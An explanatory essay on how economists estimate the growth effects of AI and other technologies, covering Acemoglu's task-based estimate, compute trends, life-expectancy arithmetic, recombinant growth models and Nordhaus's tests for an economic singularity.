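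Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) returned to the question with better data in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used the results to measure each county's access to markets. Between 1870 and 1890, a 1% improvement in access raised the value of farmland by about 1.1%. On that basis, removing all the railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64%. Fogel's substitutes would have prevented only a small part of that loss, 13% with new canals and 20% with better country roads.

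The 64% fall is compatible with Fogel's estimate because farmland produced only a small part of national income. In the published version of their article, Donaldson and Hornbeck put the annual loss at a little over 3% of national income, only moderately above Fogel's figure for agriculture. Two very different methods therefore give similar results, at least for farming. On this evidence, even railways, which took decades to build, were worth only a year or two of economic growth to the customers and landowners of American agriculture.

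### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same reasoning to AI in a paper that he circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, divides the economy into tasks and multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving in cost on each. The calculation has four inputs:

- AI can help with tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP.
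- Using AI will be profitable in 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- Where firms use it, it cuts labour costs by 27%.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks.

The first two inputs cover about 4.6% of the economy, and the last two give a cost saving of about 15% in that part. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.7% rise in TFP over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the figure because the experiments behind the 27% involved tasks that AI learns easily. His estimate was still about 0.55% in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

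The method is sound for its question, but the inputs are out of date. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision and describes what was profitable at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. The 27% is an average from two experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

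| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can help with, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Their result is almost ten times as high because three inputs differ by factors of about 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5, which multiply together. With the lowest and highest values they found in the literature, the gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

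Aghion and Bunel's 50% is easier to defend than Acemoglu's 23%, because it allows for computing costs that fall by 22% a year. Their 60% is weaker, because it comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities each job requires. It is also a share of tasks, and they assume those tasks make up a similar share of GDP.

They made a second estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches computers and the internet in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8. In both cases, the boost would end once the whole economy had adopted AI. Electricity took about thirty years to measurably raise productivity, because factory owners first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines with separate motors and rearrange the machines.

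### Later estimates

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 are higher than Acemoglu's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses his framework but treats about 42% of jobs as potentially exposed to AI. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the resulting gain as 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. The Japanese blogger himaginary discusses their abstract in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025).

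*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, sampled 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and AI saved about 80% of that time. Extended to the whole economy, this implied labour productivity growth of 1.8% a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* explains that labour receives about 64% of income in the calculation, which turns the 1.8% into about 1.1% TFP growth.

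That is about sixteen times Acemoglu's figure, yet *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two, finds that both estimates cover almost the same share of the wage bill, 18% to 20%. Most of the gap comes from the gain per task. Tasks go 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in Acemoglu's experiments and 9 to 12 times as fast in Anthropic's later data. Anthropic also leaves out the question of whether using AI is profitable, reasoning that people who already use it have decided that it is.

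The weak point is that an AI system produces the time estimates. Anthropic checked them against real software projects, with promising results, but acknowledges that the model lacks information about its users' expertise and how they work. In January 2026, the company lowered its estimate from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2 after accounting for failed tasks and for steps that AI doesn't speed up. The Decoder reported that Claude, when used through its programming interface, succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that take more than five hours.

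A better AI model would fail less often, but making it faster would add little to productivity. If a fifth of all paid work takes a fifth of the time, the same output needs 84% of the labour, and productivity rises by about 1.8% a year for ten years. If that work took no time at all, productivity would rise by only 2.3% a year. Forecasters who expect much more have to show that AI will spread to more of the economy, not just that it will get quicker at what it already does.

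The economist Jonathan Haskel instead treats AI as an innovation and projects its contribution from investment in software, research and data. In a talk listed by MS2Discovery, he expects AI to add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

Economic statistics don't yet show which estimate is right. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology, disagreed. Statisticians had cut their count of American jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, and he took this as evidence that productivity was picking up. A gain of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in such data for decades, but a gain of a full point should become hard to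 miss within a few years.

Even the high estimates are far from a singularity, or even a tenfold increase. An extra 1.2 percentage points of growth a year would make the economy about 13% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. However, most of these calculations only cover AI doing existing work more cheaply. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on the production of new ideas, which they think could permanently raise the growth rate by an amount nobody can yet estimate.

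### Hanson's city

Believers in an intelligence explosion might object that AI systems are not economies. One deep insight into how minds work might improve every part of a machine at once, and then the gain would not be limited to a small share of the system.

In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, the economist Robin Hanson replies with a parody. He points out that the land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised. People want to be there because other people are. Much of that organisation dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works. So a genius who discovered a deep theory of cities could presumably design a far better one, collect trillions, use the money to find even better theories, and eventually conquer the world.

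Hanson says nobody worries about this because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well when people get many details right, and new technology improves them gradually. He thinks the same is true of minds. They are "vast complex structures full of parts that depend intricately on each other", and no one knows enough to redesign them all at once.

If a system has a hundred parts of equal cost, making one of them ten times cheaper improves the whole system by about 1% if it uses the same amount of that part, and by 2.3% if the part's share of spending stays constant. An inventor would have to improve most of the parts to transform the system.

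But Hanson shows only that progress is unlikely to come from a single flash of insight. Many small gains can still quickly add up to a very large one. The parody even includes a reason this might happen, since each improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the value of the next improvement. Hanson never disputes that step. AI developers also have an advantage over city planners, because they can train a small model on a new design, test it and throw it away, while a badly planned city may last for centuries.

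### When the share changes

Hulten's theorem treats an activity's share of the economy as fixed, which can be badly wrong for large changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare electricity with Walmart. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, so they are equally important under the theorem, but losing most of the country's electricity would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart.

Their correction is to use the average of the share before the change and the share after it:

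change in log output ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × change in log productivity

They apply it to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and they estimate that supply fell 13% below its trend. Using the 1972 share, the loss of world output is 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, the loss is 0.61%, almost three times as much.

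When people can't easily do without something, its share of spending rises as it gets scarcer and falls as it gets cheaper. A shortage in a small sector can therefore matter far more than the sector's initial share suggests, but an improvement matters less. For example, an oil shortage is a disaster, while a glut is only a modest benefit. It is therefore a mistake for singularity forecasters to argue that because society would collapse without computers, much better computers would transform it.

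The same effect has slowed long-run growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that American TFP grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014, and that the same improvements would have raised it by 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 share. Spending moved towards the industries that improved slowly, so the fast-improving ones had less and less effect on the total.

How much the share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. If workers can change jobs freely, the model gives the following results for an activity that starts with 5% of spending.

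| Elasticity of substitution | Share after it becomes 10 times cheaper | Total output, 10 times cheaper | Total output, 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people buy a fixed amount) | 0.5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 (the share stays constant) | 5% | 1.12 times | 1.41 times |
| 2 (people switch to it heavily) | 34% | 1.45 times | 51 times |

The last row is the case most favorable to a singularity forecast, but it is the less likely one for whole industries, where most estimates of the elasticity are below one.

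AI could also gain a larger share by learning to do more kinds of work. Suppose labour earns 60% of all income and AI makes everything that workers do ten times cheaper. Output could then rise 2.2-fold if the amount of work stayed fixed, and fourfold if labour's tasks kept their share of spending. Nobody has shown that AI will get that far, but if it does, the theorem will no longer give sceptics much reason to expect a small effect.

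### Distortions and new goods

The theorem's other main condition, an efficient economy, also fails in practice. Besides making freight cheaper, railways helped manufacturing expand in places where it had been too small to be efficient. Counting those gains makes railways worth much more than Fogel thought. AI might bring similar gains, which would support the forecaster's case. But distortions can also reduce a new technology's benefits. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large technology companies already control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new competitors out.

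New goods cause a more basic problem. Nobody bought penicillin in 1930, so its share of the economy was zero, and multiplying any improvement by that share gives zero. The correction for changing shares is also proportional to the starting share, so it is zero too. Economists can sometimes get around this by treating a new good as a cheaper version of an old one, as Fogel did when he treated railways as cheaper transport. That doesn't work for penicillin, because no amount of money could buy an equivalent in 1930.

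One can instead work backwards from the share that a new good eventually reaches. If the elasticity of substitution between the new good and everything else is *σ*, and the good ends up with a share *s* of spending, the model behind the table above gives

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

for any *σ* above one. With an elasticity of 2, a new good that reaches 5% of spending makes people 5.3% better off. With an elasticity of 1.5, which means that other goods are poorer substitutes, it makes them 11% better off. To make them ten times better off, it would have to take 90% of their spending in the first case and 68% in the second.

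New goods raise the total, but usually not by enough to bear out a singularity forecast unless people end up spending most of their money on them. The exceptions are goods like penicillin, which costs very little and has few good substitutes. As the elasticity approaches one, a good can bring an enormous benefit even if it takes up only a tiny share of spending. Forecasters who expect AI to produce more discoveries like penicillin would do better to predict deaths from particular diseases rather than GDP.

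## How the effects of several technologies combine

Kurzweil expects genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to reinforce one another. In his essay *Reinventing humanity*, he predicts overlapping revolutions in all three during the first half of this century. On the website of *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, he says that genetics will let doctors reprogram the body away from disease and ageing, and that nanotechnology will put devices the size of blood cells into the body to keep it healthy and connect the brain to machines. By robotics he mainly means AI, which he considers the most important of the three.

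The same essay forecasts about 1,000 times as much progress in this century as in the last. Kurzweil gets that figure by extending the overall rate of progress, not by working out what the three technologies do together, but it illustrates how much depends on the way they combine. If the three contributed equally, each would need only a tenfold improvement if their effects multiplied, but would have to contribute 333 times the progress of the whole twentieth century if their effects added.

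With a third technology, whose gain is *c*, the formula for multiplying gains becomes

(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)(1 + *c*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *c* + *ab* + *ac* + *bc* + *abc*

If genetics alone doubled some outcome, nanotechnology alone tripled it and AI alone raised it fivefold, the combined result would be 8 times the baseline with additive gains and 30 times with multiplicative ones. The difference of 22 comes from four interaction terms, one for each pair of technologies and one for all three together. Claiming that the technologies reinforce one another means claiming that these terms are positive. Testing this would require comparing the outcome with none of the technologies, with each alone, with each pair and with all three. Nobody can do that yet, because the nanobots Kurzweil forecasts don't exist.

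His descriptions suggest that some of the terms are negative. He describes both genetics and nanotechnology as ways to prevent disease. Suppose that gene therapy prevents 60% of heart attacks, and that nanobots clearing the arteries would also prevent 60%. These effects can't simply be added, because the total would be 120%. If the two treatments work independently, the nanobots prevent 60% of the remaining 40%, for a total of 84%. If both work only in the same patients, the total stays at 60%.

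### Computing power for AI

The computing power behind AI models is a real case of multiplication. Researchers often measure it as effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

effective compute = spending × hardware performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A developer who spends twice as much money can buy twice as many chips. If the chips also do twice as much work per dollar, the developer has four times the computing power. An algorithm that needs half as many calculations then lets the developer do eight times as much as before.

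The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the group's separate estimate that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Their data ended in 2023, so the current rate could be quite different.

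| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times |
| All three multiplied | about 15 times |
| All three if the gains only added | 5.8 times |

The errors multiply too. The low ends of the two intervals give growth of about 7 times a year, and the high ends give about 32 times. Over three years, the total increase ranges from 400-fold to 32,000-fold.

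Better algorithms multiply the effect of computing power partly by definition, since researchers measure an algorithm's efficiency by how much computing power it saves. But using one figure for all developers assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion at every scale. If a new method saved 90% of the calculations in a small model and 50% in a large one, no single factor would describe its value, which would depend on how much computing power the developer was using.

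Computing per dollar, the quantity Kurzweil favours, contributes the least of the three factors. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, it accounts for about 15% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms for almost 40% and spending for nearly half. Spending isn't a technology, and it can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost more than $500 billion in five years. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept their pace, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of fifteenfold.

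### Multiplied inputs and added points

A fifteenfold increase in effective compute does not make a model fifteen times as good at any given task. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to measure the resulting improvement. It combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Scores on this index have risen by a steady number of points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, both earlier and later, the best score rose by 6 points a year. On the newer trend, the best score in early September 2026 would be about 165, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166.

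The inputs multiply every year while the index rises by a fixed amount. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, 14 points a year is about 12 points for every tenfold increase. The ratio was lower before reasoning models arrived. Computing power for training grew at about the same rate then, but the same calculation gives only 5 points for every tenfold increase. Reasoning models also use far more computing power to answer questions, which effective compute for training doesn't include.

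The index uses a statistical model much like the one behind chess ratings, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in a model's odds of solving a given problem. The straight line therefore isn't proof that AI progress is additive, since its shape depends on the choice of scale.

The same progress looks exponential on another measure, a model's time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. When Epoch AI compared trends in several measures, it took the logarithm of these horizons to put progress on a roughly linear scale. Anyone who pays for AI by the completed job will care more about the horizon in hours than about its logarithm.

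Neither scale measures how much the models are worth. A company might gain little as the horizon goes from one hour to four, then a great deal when it passes eight and the model can do a whole day's work without help. The straight line is still good enough for forecasting the index itself. Epoch's trend gives about 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next model to set a record.

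### Why curing a disease adds so few years

Life expectancy matters a great deal to Kurzweil's forecasts, and medical advances do not multiply it. In *In Search of Methuselah* (1990), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and two colleagues calculated how long Americans would live if particular diseases disappeared. Eliminating all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy at birth, as would eliminating ischaemic heart disease, caused by blocked arteries. Eliminating all circulatory disease, diabetes and cancer together would add about fifteen years.

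Eliminating one cause of death extends life only slightly because people remain at risk from the others. Someone who doesn't die of cancer at 78 may die of a stroke at 81. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years, whatever the cause, so the other risks soon grow enough to offset the one removed.

This doubling gives a simple way to estimate the gains. If medicine halves the risk of death at every age, an 80-year-old has the risk that a 72-year-old had before, and people live about eight years longer. In general, removing a fraction *f* of deaths at every age adds roughly

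8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)) years

Cancer and heart disease each cause about a fifth of American deaths. By this formula, removing either adds 2.6 years. Removing both adds 5.9, slightly more than the sum of 5.2, because some people saved from one disease would later die of the other if it remained. The three groups of disease in the 1990 study caused about 70% of deaths at the time, for which the formula gives 14 years, close to the study's figure.

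The combined effect is therefore greater than the sum of the separate effects, but still far too small to support a singularity forecast. Each halving of the death rate adds another eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 160 would take ten halvings, which would cut the risk of death at every age to about a thousandth of what it is now.

The same arithmetic applies to Kurzweil's failed forecast that life expectancy would soon rise by more than a year every year. For that to happen, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year for as long as the trend lasted. American life expectancy has actually risen by about 0.2 years per year, which corresponds to a 1.7% annual fall in death rates. Percentage falls in death rates have added years to life expectancy rather than multiplied it, just as percentage growth in effective compute has added points to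 the index.

Olshansky and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. They examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

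Many longevity researchers answer that they are trying to slow ageing, so a trend from decades without such treatments is weak evidence about the future. The biologist Steven Austad has long held this view. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone then alive would reach 150. He puts his hopes in drugs that act on ageing as a whole, some of which, such as rapamycin, lengthen the lives of mice.

If such a drug worked in people, its effect would be closer to multiplication. Suppose that, after the age of 30, people took ten years to age as much as they now do in eight. The fifty years from 30 to 80 would become 62.5, and someone who would have died at 80 would live to about 92. A second drug that slowed ageing by the same proportion through a different mechanism would lengthen all 62.5 of those years, giving a lifespan of about 108. Nobody has shown that any drug does this in humans, let alone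 that two drugs would combine in this way. Olshansky's evidence counts strongly against forecasts that rely on curing one disease after another, but much less against Austad's bet.

### Inventions made from other inventions

Technologies can also combine to make new technologies. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If every invention can become part of later ones, the number of possible inventions grows very quickly, even if each is only modestly useful.

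In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on this idea, comparing inventors to plant breeders who cross existing varieties to get better ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* summarises the model as one in which inventors combine two existing ideas and, with enough research spending and some luck, get a new one.

With *N* ideas there are *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas make 499,500. Suppose that 1% of pairs produce a useful new idea, and that inventors try every new pair as soon as it becomes available. Starting from 100 ideas, the total goes to 150, 212, 324, 624, 2,044 and then about 21,000. It grows by roughly half in each of the first three rounds and roughly tenfold in the sixth.

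Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a combinatorial model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their account, people have been combining and modifying goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this process was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. On this view, a long record of slow growth is not evidence for or against the kind of takeoff that singularity forecasters predict, because the slow period looks much the same whether or not a takeoff follows.

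Weitzman's main conclusion was that inventors run out of capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones long before they run out of possible ideas. In the example above, inventors would have to test nearly 1.9 million new pairs in the last round. If they can test only 5,000 pairs a round, they find 50 useful ideas each time, and the total grows by a fixed amount. If their capacity grows by 3% a round, the flow of new ideas also grows by 3%. In both cases, the number of untested pairs makes no difference, because there are always more than inventors can test.

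Most possible combinations of technologies are worthless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) recounts that when the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of how many combinations are possible at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream".

### From exploding combinations to steady growth

The economist Charles Jones shows that the number of possible combinations can explode without economic growth doing the same, even if researchers can evaluate all of them. In his model, ideas are recipes that either include or omit each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. The quality of each recipe is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

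The best recipe gets harder to beat as more are drawn. On average, the *K*th recipe drawn has a 1 in *K* chance of setting a record, for the same reason that record temperatures become rarer the longer people keep records in a stable climate. How far the record rises over time depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as their quality increases.

The table shows, for three standard distributions, the quality that one recipe in *K* would exceed. This is roughly the quality of the best recipe among *K*. Outstanding recipes are rarer when the distribution has a thinner tail. The columns use different units, so only the pattern down each column matters.

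| Ingredients | Recipes | Thinnest tail (Gompertz) | Thin tail (exponential) | Thicker tail (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 20 | about a million | 2.7 | 13.9 | 117 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 3.4 | 27.7 | 1,150 |
| 80 | about a trillion trillion | 4.0 | 55.5 | 27,400 |

If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, repeatedly doubling the number of ingredients, starting from 10, multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand, then a million, then a trillion, but each doubling only doubles the quality of the best recipe. Each new ingredient adds 0.69 to that quality. If the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year, even though the number of possible recipes grows much faster.

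In the column with the thinnest tail, each doubling of ingredients adds about 0.65 to productivity, which makes it grow only linearly when ingredients grow by the same 2%. With the lognormal distribution, productivity's growth rate keeps rising. Combinations therefore give exponential growth for a broad family of distributions, including the normal curve, but not for all.

Whether effects add or multiply also matters within a single invention, because it suggests which distribution of quality to expect. The sum of many small independent effects tends towards a normal distribution, and their product towards a lognormal one. So if the ingredients of a recipe each add a little to its quality, Jones's model gives steady exponential growth, but if they multiply one another's effects, it gives an explosion. This is only a rough guide, because Jones assumes that the draws are independent, and recipes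 that share most of their ingredients probably have similar quality.

Jones tests his model against patent counts. In an older model by Samuel Kortum, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year is enough for steady growth, because each improves on the last by a percentage. That fitted the data when Kortum wrote, as Americans received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model, a typical new idea is only slightly better than the previous best, so steady growth needs an exponentially rising number of new ideas each year.

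Later data fit Jones's account better. The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, including 186,000 to American inventors. Changes in patent law explain some of the increase in patents, but a separate count of breakthrough patents, those that differed from earlier patents and influenced later ones, rose more than twentyfold over about a century. The number of academic papers has grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970. Income per person did not grow correspondingly faster, so the average new idea seems to raise income by a smaller percentage than it used to.

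This evidence supports Jones over Kortum, but it is weaker as evidence about combinations, because any theory in which ideas get harder to find would predict the same growth to require more ideas. A study that Jones cites provides more direct evidence. It found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from about half in the nineteenth century to more than three quarters in recent decades. This does not establish whether new combinations speed up progress. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombining old ideas might instead crowd out fundamentally new ones.

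Using these models to rule out a singularity is also a problem because economists usually design them to reproduce the steady growth of the past. Jones describes one combinatorial model whose builders made the effect of new combinations fade to zero specifically to prevent explosive growth. That choice is reasonable for explaining the twentieth century, but it means the model can't count as evidence that growth will never explode. Jones's own model produces steady growth by assuming that the number of researchers grows steadily, which would no longer hold if AI could do research.

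Weitzman and Jones refute the simpler argument that growth must explode because the number of possible combinations does. A forecaster who relies on combinations also needs to explain who will test them and how often a test will yield something much better than what people already have.

### When to multiply

Two technologies multiply each other's effects when they improve different factors that are multiplied together to produce an outcome. Their effects add when each contributes separately to the same total, as the output of two workshops does, and overlap when either technology could replace the other. A railway and a canal between the same two towns overlap, which is why Fogel found that American railways contributed less than people had assumed.

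Cures for two different diseases are a partial exception to this rule. They serve the same end, but each is worth slightly more once the other exists, because a person cured of one disease can still die of the other.

Under this rule, the gains from Kurzweil's three revolutions multiply in some uses but not in others. Suppose drug companies test 100 compounds in patients each year and 10 work. If AI raised the number of good candidates to 1,000, and better genetics raised the share that work from 10% to 20%, the companies would have 200 new drugs a year instead of 10. The tenfold and twofold gains would multiply, as long as hospitals could run ten times as many trials. But if half of those drugs treated diseases that nanobots had already cured, patients would benefit much less from them.

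## Whether one fast-improving input can lift the whole economy

Computing has improved faster than almost any other input to production. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53% a year on average between 1940 and 2014. The effect on the whole economy depends on how far firms can use cheap computing in place of inputs that have not become cheap, such as labour, energy and land.

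### One formula for both models

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity between the two is 0.5.

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. In one widely used family, the elasticity stays the same whatever the quantities of the inputs, hence the name constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two equally important inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, output is

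*Y* = (½ *X*₁^*ρ* + ½ *X*₂^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

and *σ* is the elasticity. Both the additive and the multiplicative model are special cases. If *σ* is infinite, *ρ* is 1 and output is the average of the two inputs, so their contributions add. Coal from two mines works like this. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula approaches √(*X*₁ × *X*₂), and the inputs multiply. If *σ* is zero, output equals the smaller of the two inputs, as with left and right shoes.

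Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and then one of them improves while the other stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold improvement | After a thousandfold improvement | After an infinite improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (inputs add) | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 (inputs multiply) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
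| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0 (scarcest input decides) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 0.5 follows the arithmetic of a journey in two equal legs. If a traveller covers one leg ten times as fast, the average speed rises 1.8 times. Covering it instantly only doubles the average, because the other leg takes as long as before. (In the earlier example of an activity that became cheaper, workers could leave it for other jobs, so output rose a little even at an elasticity of zero. Here the second input is fixed.)

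So when only one input improves, growth is explosive if the inputs add. This is consistent with the earlier result that two tenfold gains give 19 times the baseline if they add and 100 times if they multiply, because that comparison held fixed what each technology does alone and varied their combined effect. In the CES formula, the combined effect is fixed, since improving both inputs tenfold always raises output tenfold, and the elasticity determines how much each improvement does alone. If the inputs add, the first improvement raises output from 1 to 5.5 and the second raises it from 5.5 to 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first raises it only to 1.8, and almost all the gain comes with the second.

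Critics of singularity forecasts who show that AI merely adds to output therefore still have to show that the amount it adds will stay small. Suppose computing contributes 1% of an economy's output and its contribution grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. If the two add, computing makes up more than half of output after twelve years, and the economy's annual growth rate has risen from about 2.5% to about 26%.

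A better argument for modest effects is that the inputs are poor substitutes for one another. People can't eat the output of their iPhones, as Nordhaus points out, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described one consequence in the 1960s, using the performing arts. A string quartet still needs four players and about as much playing time as it did two centuries ago. As factories become more productive they pay higher wages, and concert promoters have to pay more too or lose their musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to them, spending shifts towards work whose productivity barely grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is the effect that held back American TFP in Baqaee and Farhi's calculation.

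In Nordhaus's formula, the ratio of two sectors' spending shares changes each year by (*σ* − 1) times the difference in their productivity growth, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose people spend half their money on a sector that improves by 10% a year and half on one that never improves, and *σ* is 0.5. The ratio of the fast sector's share to the slow sector's then falls by 5% a year. Total growth drops from 5% a year to 2.7% after twenty years and 0.5% after sixty, even though the fast sector keeps improving by 10% a year.

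With an elasticity of 1.5, the cost disease reverses. Consumers shift their spending towards the fast sector, and growth climbs towards 10% a year. It can't go higher, because consumers can at most spend everything on that sector. So even very flexible consumers can't produce a singularity on their own.

Nordhaus tested for the effect in American spending on 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods, such as telephones and internet access, got cheaper and gained share as a group, but the six categories in that group did not follow a consistent pattern.

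### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

Production differs from consumption because people can use computers to make more computers. In Nordhaus's model, output comes from labour and information capital, which includes computers and software. Labour grows slowly if at all, while the quality of information capital improves at a constant rate. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in more capital.

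If the elasticity between capital and labour is below one, capital's share of income shrinks towards zero and growth per person eventually stops. At exactly one, growth is steady. Above one, capital's share rises towards 100%, and the economy ends up as information capital making more information capital. The growth rate of output is then approximately

*h* + *s* × (output per unit of capital)

where *h* is the rate at which capital improves and *s* is the share of output that people save. Output per unit of capital itself grows at the rate *h*, so the growth rate keeps rising. With a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth goes off the top of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years. Output never becomes infinite at a finite date in this model, and Nordhaus counts growth of 20% a year as a singularity.

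The threshold at one makes the model hard to use for forecasting. Elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to opposite results in the long run, but an economist would struggle to tell them apart in real data.

### Six tests

Nordhaus therefore looked for other signs that the American economy was on the explosive path.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data to about 2015 showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
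| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the part made up of computers had slipped | Positive |
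| Hidden progress appearing outside the technology industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The first result shows that the most important number, the elasticity of substitution, is hard to estimate from the data. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technology favours neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. For information capital alone, the elasticity was above one over the whole period from 1929 to 2015, but only about 0.6 for computers and communication equipment after 2000.

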